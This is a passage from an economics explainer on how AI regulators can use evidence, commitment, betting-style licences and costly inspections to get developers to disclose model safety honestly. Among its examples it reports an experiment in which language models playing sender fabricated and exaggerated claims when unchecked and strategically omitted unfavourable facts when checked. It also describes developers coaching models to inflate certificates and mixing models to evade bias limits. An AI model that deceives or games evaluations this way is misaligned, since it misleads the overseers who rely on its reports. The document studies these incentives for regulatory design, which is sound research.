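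Suppose again that a regulator thinks a developer is safe with probability 0.6, but that unsafe developers come in many varieties, and that every safe developer and three quarters of the unsafe ones can get a certain certificate. Then 90% of developers can show it, and 0.6/0.9, or exactly 2/3, of those are safe, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them. Safe developers could prove more but have no reason to, and the remaining unsafe developers can't get the certificate. Both conditions hold, so this is an equilibrium, and the regulator's expected payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0. If every safe developer proved that it was safe, the regulator's expected payoff would be 0.6. That is also an equilibrium, and the theory doesn't determine which of the two will occur.

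A few more options don't solve the problem. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, work through an example with a seller, a buyer and three possible purchases, which applies equally well to licensing. Let the regulator refuse a release if it expects *t* to be below 1/2, allow a limited one between 1/2 and 3/4, and allow a full one above that. A limited release is worth 0.5 to the developer and a full release is worth 1. With full disclosure, the developer expects 0.375. In its favourite equilibrium it expects 0.5625, because the regulator makes these decisions:

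| Decision | Developers who receive it |
|---|---|
| Refuse | *t* below 0.25 |
| Limited release | *t* between 0.3125 and 0.6875 |
| Full release | *t* between 0.25 and 0.3125, or above 0.6875 |

A developer at level 0.3 gets a full release, though the regulator would refuse this if it knew the developer's level. The developer truthfully reports that it belongs to one of the two groups in the bottom row, and all the best developers report the same. The average level in that row is exactly 0.75, so the regulator allows the release.

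Developers can prove their levels, which limits how far this can go. If a limited release were worth 0.6, developers would prefer an arrangement that gave limited releases to some types above 0.75. But those types could prove that they deserved a full release, so the arrangement can't be an equilibrium.

The sign to look for is that even the strongest applicants submit only the weakest evidence that wins approval. A regulator that can set the release at any size gives them a reason to submit stronger evidence.

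### When the regulator takes the gain

A regulator that can adjust its decisions very finely can create the opposite problem, because developers then have reason to fear that it will learn too much about them. In the ratchet effect, for example, a firm that reveals low costs faces a tougher contract next time.

Suppose a company would spend up to *θ* on safeguards rather than cancel a planned release. The company knows *θ*, while the regulator thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator sets a spending requirement *r*. If *r* is no more than *θ*, the company goes ahead and keeps *θ* − *r*, and the regulator gains *r*. Otherwise the company cancels and both get 0. A company that proves its *θ* faces a requirement of exactly *θ* and keeps nothing.

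This has the same structure as a shop that sets its price after a customer reveals what she would pay, which is the leading application in Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*. They make three assumptions:

- The sender never strictly gains by fully revealing its type.
- Every message has a worst-case type, meaning one that no other type able to send the message would want the receiver to mistake it for. In this example, it is the company that can bear the most spending.
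- Types vary continuously, and small changes in the receiver's beliefs can be chosen so that they don't upset its decisions.

They compare disclosure with *information design*, in which the sender commits, before learning its type, to a test whose result the receiver will see. The test can be as coarse or as random as the sender likes. Their main result is that, for any pair of expected payoffs such a test could produce, there is an equilibrium with payoffs arbitrarily close to that pair in which the sender chooses what to disclose after learning its type.

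The proof begins by dividing the types into groups. Each type proves which group it belongs to and nothing more. If a company sends any other message, the regulator assumes the worst-case type and sets the requirement accordingly. The company then does no better than if it had revealed everything, which by the first assumption is no better than proving only its group. A random test could put the same type sometimes in one group and sometimes in another, but a company choosing for itself would always pick the better group. With a continuous range of types, one can imitate the random test by cutting the range into thin slices and assigning whole slices to groups. This is impossible with only two types, so the result can fail.

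In the spending example, the range of outcomes is wide:

| What companies prove | Company expects | Regulator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Exactly how much they can bear | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only whether *θ* is in ½–1, ¼–½, ⅛–¼ and so on | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Groups chosen to suit companies best | Almost 0.25 | About 0.25 |
| Groups chosen to suit both sides worst | About 0 | About 0.25 |

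If companies had no evidence, only the first row would be possible, and the regulator would require ½ and half of all companies would cancel. In the third row, companies between ½ and 1 face a requirement of ½, those between ¼ and ½ face ¼, and nobody cancels. Both sides gain from the partial disclosure. In the second row, the regulator takes anything short of full proof as a sign that the company could meet a higher requirement, so companies reveal everything and end up worse off than if no evidence existed.

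Ali and colleagues also consider senders who very slightly prefer to tell the whole truth. This preference rules out equilibria in which companies cancel releases that could have gone ahead, but it does not determine how the company and the regulator divide the gain.

Companies that prove they fall within a broad range but refuse to say where may be protecting themselves in this way. In this example, the companies that could afford the most also have the most to lose from disclosing an exact figure, so a regulator that took their vagueness as a sign of weak safeguards would have it backwards.

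The US Congress faced a version of this problem with genetic tests. If insurers could use the results, customers might have to disclose them to get a reasonable offer. In 2008 Congress banned health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results. Ali and colleagues find that such a ban could help or hurt customers. It could hurt them because partial disclosure can get them better terms than no disclosure.

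If a regulator can commit in advance to how it will respond to evidence, evidence can only add achievable outcomes, because the regulator can always promise to ignore it. Without that commitment, evidence can also remove outcomes. Suppose *t* is uniform from 0 to 1 and a cautious developer values a release of *a* at √*a*. If no developer can prove its level, the regulator allows everyone 0.5, and the developer's payoff is √0.5, or 0.71. If every developer can prove its level, unraveling makes full disclosure the only equilibrium, and the developer's expected payoff falls to 0.67. The developer would prefer the first outcome but can't restore it by staying silent, because the regulator would now take silence as evidence of a low *t*.

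### How people and language models treat silence

All of these models assume that the regulator draws the right conclusion from silence, but people often don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

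Even slight credulity in a regulator can do a lot of harm. Suppose the regulator estimates a silent developer's level by putting one quarter of the weight on the average of all developers, 0.5, and three quarters on the true average of the silent ones. If developers below *x* stay silent, the estimate is ¼ × ½ + ¾ × *x*/2. The developer at the cutoff is indifferent when this equals *x*, which gives *x* = 0.2. A disclosure cost of 0.1 would produce the same cutoff, but here the regulator also overrates silent developers, estimating their level at 0.2 when their average is 0.1. Disclosure is already free in this example, so lowering its cost wouldn't help. Officials who regularly learn silent developers' true levels might do better, since feedback seems to be what Jin and colleagues' receivers lacked.

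*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) compared messages that can be false with messages that can't. In the experiment, 384 New York University students played a game with two blue balls and one red one. A computer drew a ball, and the receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour, while the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. Senders could name either colour under one rule, but could only name the true colour or say nothing under the other. A receiver who learns nothing from the sender should guess blue, which earns the sender nothing.

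Each sender first announced a plan for what to say about each colour. In some sessions, the sender could privately revise the plan after seeing the ball, and the revision had a 20% chance of replacing the plan. The revisions show what senders do when they aren't bound by their plan. The researchers measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the guesses of a receiver who drew the right conclusions would match the ball's colour. The revisions scored 0.02 when senders could lie and 0.99 when they could only tell the truth or stay silent.

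That is close to complete unraveling, though in an easy case with two colours and proof that was free and always available. It also measures only what senders revealed, not whether the real receivers understood them. In the sessions where plans had only a 20% chance of standing, senders with verifiable messages revealed less than the theory predicts, as in earlier experiments. The researchers also cite field studies in which unraveling failed for food nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

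Binding plans made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't. A sender that can only tell the truth or stay silent does best by committing to stay silent about every red ball and disclose half of the blue ones. A silent sender is then equally likely to have a red or a blue ball, so the receiver is willing to guess red. In the 80% sessions, senders' plans with verifiable messages scored 0.83, against 0.99 for their revisions. A developer that can bind itself to a disclosure policy before testing its model could do the same, publishing some of its failures to make its silence look better.

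Both sides may increasingly leave this work to AI systems. Mahmud and colleagues designed a game in which five language models took turns as sender and receiver, with 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable. They then replayed matches under different rules, with Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver. Without checking, the sender fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth of anything the sender disclosed, fabrication largely disappeared and the sender left out unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under this rule.

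The models did not discount omitted facts much. In games with 12 facts, all five receivers rated omitted facts somewhat below average. With 24 facts, Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-4.1 mini treated them as about average, as a credulous regulator would. This may have been partly sensible, because each claim lowered the sender's payoff and senders sometimes had reason to omit a harmless fact. Still, Gemini omitted the most, and the researchers conclude that this made receivers more pessimistic and Gemini less persuasive. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at interpreting omissions or exploiting them.

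## Writing a rule that asks for evidence

A regulator can publish a rule before anyone applies, rather than wait to see what developers volunteer. The rule lists what developers should report and submit, and fixes the regulator's response to every report and document it might receive. Economists call such a rule a *mechanism*. We assume for now that the regulator will certainly keep to it.

### Which lies the rule has to prevent

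If developers can only make soft statements, a rule has to stop every type from gaining by imitating any other. Evidence shortens that list. In the approval example, let *p* be the probability that the regulator approves a safe developer and *r* the probability that it approves an unsafe one. With soft statements alone, the rule has to satisfy two constraints:

- A safe developer must not gain by posing as unsafe, so *p* ≥ *r*.
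- An unsafe developer must not gain by posing as safe, so *r* ≥ *p*.

As before, the two together lead the regulator to refuse everyone. If the rule demands a proof that only safe developers have, an unsafe developer can't pose as safe. The constraint *r* ≥ *p* then no longer applies, and the regulator can set *p* = 1 and *r* = 0.

Which type of developer holds the evidence matters a great deal. Suppose that only unsafe developers have anything to show, such as the log of a failed test, and that safe developers can't prove they have no such log. Now a safe developer can't pose as unsafe, so the constraint *p* ≥ *r* disappears instead, but no safe developer was tempted to do that anyway. The constraint *r* ≥ *p* remains, so to get the failure log, the regulator would have to approve developers that hand one over at least as often as those that don't. It is therefore back to refusing everyone.

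### Separating the report from the document

Economists designing rules that don't ask for evidence rely on the *revelation principle*. Under this principle, a simple rule that asks people their type and gives them no reason to lie can produce any outcome that a complicated procedure can. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in 1986 that this can fail when people can tell some lies but not others. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) explains that it then matters which types a person can imitate and also which types *those* types can imitate.

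Suppose independent testers grade models 1, 2 or 3 for safety, with 3 the safest. By coaching its model, a company can get a certificate at most one grade higher than the model deserves. It can also get a lower grade on purpose. The regulator wants to approve models that deserve a 2 or a 3. If it accepts a certificate of 2, models that deserve a 1 will get through. It therefore has to require a 3, which companies whose models deserve a 2 can get by coaching. The rule works only because those companies submit certificates that overstate how safe their models are. No rule could approve the same models and also lead every company to submit the grade its model deserves.

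In *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, published in 2007, Bull and Watson (2002) treat what a company says separately from what it shows. A company that deserves a 2 can say so truthfully and still hand over a certificate of 3. That certificate is its maximal evidence, because any company able to get a 3 can get the other grades too. Bull and Watson show that when evidence is normal, meaning that every type has maximal evidence, the regulator needs only one round, in which the developer reports its type and submits its evidence. In more general settings, the regulator may need three stages. In *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, Deneckere and Severinov (2008) likewise extend the revelation principle to people who can send any combination of their messages, and find that a single round can fall short for people who can't.

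For normal evidence, Ben-Porath and colleagues give two conditions that are necessary and sufficient for an outcome to be achievable. The decision that type *t* receives is written *a*(*t*), and the value of a decision *a* to type *t* is written *u*(*a*, *t*).

1. No type gains by copying another whose maximal evidence it can produce. That is, *u*(*a*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*a*(*t*′), *t*) whenever type *t* can send the maximal evidence of type *t*′.
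2. The regulator can punish a developer that doesn't produce the expected evidence. For every message *m* there must be a decision *q* such that *u*(*a*(*t*), *t*) ≥ *u*(*q*, *t*) for every type *t* that can send *m*.

The rule requires maximal evidence because this is the hardest evidence for other types to copy, so requiring it removes as many constraints as possible.

In the approval example, the condition on punishment is met because every developer dislikes a refusal. It can fail when developers want different things. Suppose a review team can't stop a model's release and has time to test either its cyber safeguards or its biological ones. One type of developer has weak cyber safeguards and the other has weak biological ones. Each has internal records that prove where it is weak. The regulator wants to test the weak area, but each developer wants the team to test the other one. Neither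 type can copy the other, because it can't produce the other's records, but either can withhold its own. Whichever area the team tests in response, one type gets the test it wanted. If the team tossed a coin instead, both types would still withhold their records, because they prefer an even chance of the easy test to the certainty of the hard one.

The regulator could solve this with a response that both types of developer dislike, such as a month's delay. Alternatively, it could use a legal power to make developers choose from a fixed list of documents, which rules out submitting nothing. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, show that this kind of control can achieve outcomes that are otherwise impossible, but that this control adds nothing when evidence is normal and there is some decision that every type likes least. A regulator that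 can refuse or delay any release therefore has less need for powers to compel particular documents.

The two conditions also confirm that a committed regulator never loses achievable outcomes by accepting evidence. An outcome that soft statements can achieve already satisfies the constraint for every pair of types, so it satisfies the shorter list. To punish a missing document, the regulator can use the decision meant for any one type, since no other type prefers that decision to its own. For example, the regulator could commit to allowing everyone a release of 0.5. This would restore the outcome that the cautious developer lost when proof became possible, though the regulator's decisions would be less accurate.

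### Requesting one document at random

The rules above assume that a developer can show everything it has. If the regulator has time to examine only one item, it can overcome this limit by not saying in advance which item it will ask for.

Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with three types and two documents. One type has only the first document, another has only the second, and the third has both. The regulator wants to pay 1 to the type with both documents and nothing to the others, but it can look at only one document. If it always asked for the first, it would also pay the type that has only that one. So the regulator invites developers to claim that they have both, then tosses a coin to decide which document to ask for. It pays the developer 1 for producing that document and fines it 10 for failing to.

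A developer with both documents is certain to receive 1. If a developer with only one document claims to have both, its expected payoff is ½ × 1 − ½ × 10 = −4.5, so it admits the truth and gets 0. The regulator can therefore infer that a developer that claims to have both documents does have them, even though it sees only one.

The fine in this example is much larger than it needs to be. A fine of *F* deters the bluff if ½ − ½*F* is no more than 0, so a fine of 1 is enough. The required fine grows with the number of documents. A developer with nine documents out of ten would avoid the fine nine times in ten, so the fine would have to be at least nine times the reward.

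A fine that is too large also drives away honest developers. Suppose a developer has both documents but fails to find the requested one in time with probability 0.1. With a fine of 10, its expected payoff is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so it doesn't apply. With a fine of 2, its expected payoff is 0.7, while a bluffer's is still negative, at −0.5.

The regulator may be unable to impose even modest fines. With two documents, the fine has to match the value of approval, which may far exceed California's maximum of $1 million per violation. A deposit could serve the same purpose. The developer would pay it when applying and get it back after producing the document, so the regulator wouldn't have to win a lawsuit to collect. But if the regulator can only approve or refuse, a developer with one document loses nothing by bluffing and succeeds half the time.

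A published order of preference for evidence can help even without fines. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can prove only one of a product's good qualities. The same model can describe a developer with two safeguards, A and B, each of which has an even chance of working. If developers choose at random which working safeguard to show, a regulator who sees one successful demonstration should expect 1.33 working safeguards on average. If everyone understands that developers show A whenever it works, and B only when A doesn't, the regulator should expect an average of 1.5 after seeing A and exactly one after seeing B. Developers follow the order willingly, because showing B when A works would make them look worse.

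Random requests are useful only when developers can't present all their evidence at once. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz find that randomness adds nothing when evidence is normal, meaning that developers can present all of it at once, and every type of developer likes the same decision least. In that case, the regulator can simply ask for all the evidence.

### How people use a limited check

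Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied the weaker kind of regulator, which can check one thing and then only accept or reject. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (2018), Burdea, Montero and Sefton tested Glazer and Rubinstein's theory on 192 people at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards, each numbered from 1 to 9, and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver saw one of the cards, then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted. Receivers earned a point for accepting a hand that totalled at least 11 or rejecting one that didn't. In half of the sessions the receiver chose which card to see, and in the other half the sender chose.

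According to Glazer and Rubinstein's theory, a receiver that chooses which card to see should pick the one with the higher claim, and accept only if the claim is true and the card is at least a 7. This rule makes some mistakes. For example, it wrongly accepts a hand of 7 and 1 and wrongly rejects a hand of 6 and 5. But it is right for 66 of the 81 possible hands, compared with 61 if the receiver ignores what the sender says. When the sender chooses the card, the best possible rule is also right for 66 hands, so in theory the receiver loses nothing by letting the sender choose.

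| | Receiver chose the card | Sender chose the card |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes that matched the theory | 75% | 83% |
| Receiver's average points per round | 0.782 | 0.767 |
| Points from applying the theoretical rule to the same senders | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| Most points possible against those senders | 0.854 | 0.827 |

Giving up control did not significantly harm the receivers. In both versions, about 80% of senders with bad hands lied, but senders who chose which card to show nearly always showed their higher one, which made their evidence easy to interpret. Receivers who chose which card to check picked the one with the higher claim only 65% of the time, even though that claim was more likely to be false. The results were similar when the researchers lowered the winning total to 9.

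Receivers would have done better by following the rule than they did by using their own judgement. Senders who knew the rule might have lied differently, but receivers would have averaged 0.813 even if senders had exploited it perfectly. That is significantly more than receivers earned when the sender chose the card, but not significantly more than they earned when they chose it themselves. An agency whose reviewers rely on their own judgement, as these students did, could gain from a written procedure even if it were not bound to follow it.

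### When the regulator's promise adds nothing

Glazer and Rubinstein found that, in theory, the receiver doesn't need to commit to a rule, because the best rule is also an equilibrium of the game in which the receiver can act freely after seeing the evidence. Ben-Porath and colleagues report that Sher in 2011 and Hart, Kremer and Perry in 2017 extended this result to wider classes of problem.

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, extend it to several competing applicants, and explain why a promise wouldn't help. Take a group of types that all send the same evidence, so that the regulator treats each as if it were average for the group:

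- A type that is better than average would gladly prove it. If it hasn't done so, it must lack the evidence, and no promise can change that.
- A type that is worse than average may be hiding evidence. The regulator could promise a reward for revealing it, but the reward would have to be a more generous decision, and the regulator wanted the information so that it could be less generous.

Suppose a regulator has one place on a pilot scheme and two applicants whose safeguards are equally likely to justify any level from 0 to 1. The first has proof of its level with probability 75% and the second with probability 96%. In the earlier model of developers that may have nothing to show, the regulator rates the first applicant at 1/3 if it stays silent and the second at 1/6. The best rule gives the place to the first applicant unless the second proves a level above 1/3, in which case whichever proves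 the higher level wins. This rule favours the applicant that is less likely to have evidence, because its silence is less suspicious. The regulator doesn't need to promise to follow the rule, because it is already choosing the applicant that looks better.

According to the survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues, commitment adds nothing if, under some optimal rule, the regulator does equally well whichever best reply the developer chooses. Every approve-or-refuse decision meets this general condition if no type of developer is indifferent between the two answers. So does any problem in which each type either always wants a higher decision or always wants a lower one, and some optimal rule does not randomize.

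However, these results show only that the regulator *can* do as well without a promise. In the earlier safety certificate example, the regulator got 0.6 in one equilibrium, but 0 in another where safe developers submitted only the certificate. If the regulator bound itself to refuse the certificate and accept only full proof, it would ensure that the parties play the first equilibrium and that it gets 0.6.

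### When the promise matters

Ben-Porath and colleagues give an example in which commitment makes an enormous difference. There are 1,000 types of developer, numbered 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001, and each of the others has probability 1/1001. Every type can prove its number except type 1,000, which can prove nothing. The developer wants the regulator to name as high a number as possible. The regulator gets 1 for naming the right number and 0 otherwise.

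Without commitment, the regulator names 1,000 when a developer is silent, because a developer of type 1,000 is always silent and that type is more likely than any other single type. Every developer likes that answer, so nobody proves anything, and the regulator is right with probability 2/1001. If the regulator commits to naming 0 whenever a developer is silent, every developer that can prove its number does so, and the regulator is right with probability 999/1001.

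That promise is awkward to keep because, once the rule is working, a silent developer must be type 1,000, and the regulator has to name 0 while knowing that the answer is 1,000. If developers suspect that it will name 1,000 instead, they will all stay silent again.

Suppose the regulator's loss is the square of its error. Naming 0 for type 1,000 then produces a very large loss, so the regulator does better by raising its answer to silence. The higher answer gives the lowest types a reason to stay silent, but mistakes about them are small. The best answer is about 61.8, with types 1 to 61 staying silent alongside type 1,000. This is exactly the average of the silent types, so a regulator with no commitment would give the same answer. Commitment helps most when the regulator gets little credit for being nearly right.

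Commitment is also valuable to a regulator that would otherwise take everything a developer reveals it can bear. In the earlier spending example, the most a company would spend on safeguards before cancelling a release was some amount between 0 and 1. Without evidence, the company's expected gain was 0.125 and the regulator's was 0.25. Suppose the regulator commits to require 70% of whatever amount a company proves it could bear, and the full 1 from any company that proves nothing. Every company then proves its figure and goes ahead with the release, and the expected gains rise to 0.15 for the company and 0.35 for the regulator. But a company that proves it could bear 0.8 owes only 0.56, and a regulator free to change its mind would ask for the other 0.24, so a statute that fixed the percentage would be more credible than an official's assurance.

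The regulator could commit to take 100%, but companies would then have no reason to gather the proof. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) studies rules for people who must first search for their evidence. A regulator that pays for its own checks has a commitment problem too, because once developers are honest, it has no reason to keep paying.

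### Making developers bet on their own models

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design a rule for a regulator that can test a model but can't see its internal parameters or how the developer trained it. They assume the developer knows more than the regulator about how the model will perform, and that the regulator can tie the developer's revenue to the test results. The developer's type is the probability distribution of results that its model generates.

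The regulator sets an entry fee and offers a menu of licences. Each licence specifies how much revenue the developer may earn for each possible test result, up to a cap. A developer that enters pays the fee and picks a licence before it sees the results. The regulator aims to design the menu so that no developer with a non-compliant model can expect to recover its fee, while every developer with a compliant model can expect a profit.

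Suppose the law requires a model to respond safely to more than 90% of test prompts. The regulator charges a fee of 9 for a licence that pays 10 if the model responds safely to one randomly chosen prompt, and nothing otherwise. A developer whose model is safe 95% of the time expects to receive 9.5, so it pays the fee. If its model were safe 80% of the time, it would expect 8 and wouldn't pay. At exactly 90%, it would break even. The regulator can learn very little from one prompt, but it can infer whether the model meets the requirement from whether the developer pays the fee.

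A cautious developer might not risk 9 on a single prompt, so Singh and colleagues also describe a licence whose value starts at the fee and changes with each result. Each test multiplies the value by 1 + *λ*(*h* − 0.9), where *h* is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the developer chooses the size of its bet, *λ*. If *λ* is 0.5, each safe response raises the value by 5% and each unsafe one cuts it by 45%. For a model that is safe 95% of the time, the expected value grows by 2.5% per test and reaches nearly 12 times the fee after 100 tests, before the cap. If the model is safe 90% of the time, the expected value stays equal to the fee, and at 80% it falls to less than 1% of the fee after 100 tests.

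Their main theorem is that a menu of this kind can enforce a legal requirement if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and *convex*, which means that any mixture of non-compliant models is itself non-compliant. A developer can create a mixture by answering each query with one of two models chosen at random. The mixture's expected revenue is an average of what the two models would earn. If neither model can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, so no menu can admit the mixture while keeping both models out.

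A minimum safety rate passes this test, because two models below 90% can't average more than 90%, but a limit on bias in either direction fails it. If the law forbids a model to favour either of two groups by 60 percentage points or more, a company could alternate between two models that strongly favour opposite groups, and the average gap would be zero. One of Singh and colleagues' experiments concerns a limit of this kind. Their licence avoids the problem by scoring whether the model's predictions for a pair of people differ at all, which is a stricter standard. A model that decided by coin toss would treat both groups alike, but its predictions for a pair would differ half the time.

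In another experiment, they trained two image classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The non-compliant one tended to rely on whether the background was water or land, and the researchers trained the compliant one to rely on it less. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the compliant model's licence grew to the cap, and the other model's never recovered its fee. The mechanism worked as intended, but the regulator had an unusual advantage because the researchers based its definition of non-compliance on the non-compliant model itself. The developers were also simulated, so the experiment can't show whether real companies would stay out when, in theory, they should.

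The scheme also depends on the model behaving in use as it does in the test, and on failures being common enough to measure. Suppose the law allowed no more than one unsafe response in a million. Even with the largest permitted bet, each safe response would raise the licence's value by only about a millionth. A model that never gave an unsafe response would need about 2.8 million tests before its licence reached the same multiple of the fee as the cap in the bird experiment.

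## Deciding when to inspect

Under the arrangements described so far, the developer controls the evidence. Even when a rule punishes withholding a document, the developer can withhold it and accept the punishment. A regulator with the power to inspect can run its own tests or read the company's files without the developer's consent. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe this as reversing the property rights over evidence. Inspection takes money and staff time, so the regulator has to choose which claims to check.

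### Which claims to check

The economist Robert Townsend began the formal study of this problem in 1979. In his model, a borrower knows how much a project earned, and the lender can find out only by paying for an audit. If audits can't be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. Suppose the borrower owes 50. The lender audits only if the borrower claims to have earned less than that, and then takes everything the audit finds. A borrower who earned 80 would keep 30 after paying the debt, but would lose all 80 if he claimed to have earned less than 50.

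The lender audits reports of low earnings because borrowers gain by understating what they earned. Developers gain by overstating how safe they are, so a regulator has to check claims of high safety instead.

Townsend's contract depends on payments between the two sides. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) derives the best rule for awarding one prize among several applicants without payments or fines. The earlier pilot scheme had one place and two applicants, A and B, whose levels were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This time neither has proof, but the regulator can spend 0.1 to learn an applicant's true level. The best rule is to pick a favourite, say A. If B claims a level no higher than some threshold *v*, A gets the place and nobody is checked. If B claims a level above *v*, the regulator checks whichever applicant made the higher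 claim and gives it the place if the claim is true.

At the threshold, the regulator is indifferent between giving A the place unchecked and paying to give it to the better applicant. The first option is worth ½, A's average level. The second is worth the average of the higher of A's level and *v*, minus the cost:

½ + *v*²/2 − 0.1 = ½, which gives *v* = √0.2, or about 0.45.

With this rule, the regulator expects 0.596, compared with 0.567 if it always checked the higher claim and 0.5 if it never checked. B can't gain by exaggerating, because it can win only with a claim that the regulator checks. When B's claim is below the threshold, A wins whatever A claims.

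An applicant is more likely to be the favourite the more expensive it is to check. This uses the regulator's budget well, but it also rewards companies for being hard to inspect.

### How often to inspect

In the approval example, a developer is safe with probability 0.6 and gains 1 from approval. The regulator gains 1 by approving a safe developer and loses 2 by approving an unsafe one. Now suppose that, before deciding, the regulator can inspect a developer that claims to be safe. An inspection costs the regulator 0.1 and always reveals whether the developer is safe. A developer caught lying gets no approval and pays a fine of 4, from which the regulator gains nothing.

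If the regulator inspects a share *i* of safety claims, an unsafe developer that lies expects

(1 − *i*) × 1 − *i* × 4 = 1 − 5*i*.

This is zero at *i* = 0.2, so inspecting 20% of claims is just enough to deter lying. If the regulator commits to that rate, only safe developers claim to be safe. The regulator approves all of them and pays to inspect one in five, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.588. If proof were free, its expected payoff would be 0.6.

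A regulator that hasn't committed would notice that every claim was true and save 0.1 each time by not inspecting. But if it never inspected, every unsafe developer would lie. In equilibrium, unsafe developers lie just often enough to make inspection worth its cost:

1. Inspecting a false claim saves the regulator a loss of 2. If a share *s* of claims are false, the regulator is indifferent about inspecting when 2*s* = 0.1, so *s* is 5%.
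2. The other 95% of claims come from safe developers, who make up 0.6 of all developers. Claims therefore come from 0.6/0.95, or 0.632, of all developers, and false claims from 0.032.
3. Unsafe developers make up 0.4 of all developers, so each lies with probability 0.0316/0.4, or about 7.9%.
4. An unsafe developer is willing to lie only some of the time if it is indifferent, so the regulator must still inspect 20% of claims.

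Because the regulator is indifferent, we can calculate its payoff as if it inspected every claim. Each claim would then be worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the payoff is 0.632 × 0.85 ≈ 0.537.

Both regulators inspect 20% of claims, but only the committed one can deter all lying, because it can set its rate slightly above 20% and keep it there. Most of the uncommitted regulator's losses come from the 80% of liars it doesn't inspect.

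A bigger fine doesn't help the uncommitted regulator. If the fine were 9, inspecting 10% of claims would be enough to make unsafe developers indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so the regulator would inspect half as often. The share who lie would still be 7.9%, because it depends only on the cost of inspection and the loss from a wrong approval. The committed regulator's payoff, however, would rise to 0.594.

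Commitment matters more when inspections are expensive. With the fine back at 4:

| Cost of an inspection | Committed regulator expects | Uncommitted regulator expects | Unsafe developers who lie to an uncommitted regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.588 | 0.537 | 7.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.564 | 0.388 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.200 | 50% |

In disclosure, by contrast, commitment often adds nothing, because the regulator would choose to treat silence as bad news anyway. The pilot scheme has the same difficulty as the approval example. When B truthfully claims 0.8, the regulator pays 0.1 to confirm what it already believes.

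### When inspectors accuse the wrong company

Suppose inspectors still catch every liar but wrongly find 5% of the safe developers they inspect to be unsafe. A safe developer has a 20% chance of being inspected, so its chance of a wrongful finding is 1%. It would lose 5 from such a finding, counting both the lost approval and the fine, which makes its expected loss 0.05. The regulator's payoff falls from 0.588 to 0.582 because the regulator sometimes turns away a safe developer.

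The regulator can't reduce the harm to safe developers by inspecting less often and fining more. Let *i* be the chance of inspection, *F* the fine, *d* the share of inspected liars that inspectors catch, and *e* the share of inspected safe developers that they wrongly accuse. To deter lying, *i* × *d* × (1 + *F*) must be at least 1. A safe developer expects to lose *i* × *e* × (1 + *F*), so this loss is at least *e*/*d*. If *e* is 0.05, the minimum loss is 0.05 when inspectors catch every liar they inspect and 0.1 when they catch half. Rare inspections with huge fines also make the loss less predictable, which a cautious company would dislike.

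More accurate inspections reduce the harm. If the regulator had to confirm a violation with a second, independent inspection before acting, the error rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and so would a safe developer's expected loss. The regulator would need that second inspection for only 1% of safe developers. This assumes that liars fail both inspections and that the second team doesn't repeat the first team's mistake. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, find that unreliable checks make it much harder to design rules that get people to report their own performance honestly.

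Wrongful findings matter most when a developer can choose not to apply. In the United States, a company can decline to take part in the voluntary federal framework, and in Europe it can keep a model off the market. A uniform fine deters the developers with the least to gain from approval. For example, with a 1% chance of a wrongful finding and a fine of 4, a safe developer that values approval at less than about 0.04 does better by not applying.

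An inspection can also hurt a developer that passes it, by taking up its engineers' time or exposing its secrets. If these harms amount to a loss of 0.5 per inspection, a 20% inspection rate causes an average loss of 0.1, twice the expected loss from wrongful findings. Inspecting less often and imposing larger fines does reduce this burden.

### When the law limits the fine

A regulator that inspects before deciding can deter lying without fines, because a developer caught lying also loses the approval. It has to inspect a share 1/(1 + *F*) of claims, where *F* is the fine. With no fine, it must inspect every claim, and its expected payoff is 0.54. Inspections reduce the regulator's payoff only slightly in this example, so losing the power to fine lowers it by less than 0.05.

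Limits on fines do much more harm if the regulator learns the truth only after it decides. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies a competition in which the organiser discovers the winner's true quality afterwards and can then destroy only part of the prize's value. For example, the winner may already have enjoyed some of the prize, or a court may side with the winner.

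If the organiser can destroy 30% of the value, a liar keeps 70%. A weak applicant will therefore tell the truth only if honesty gives it at least 70% of the strongest applicant's chance of winning. With many applicants, the best rule is to shortlist everyone above a bar and some of those below it, then draw the winner at random.

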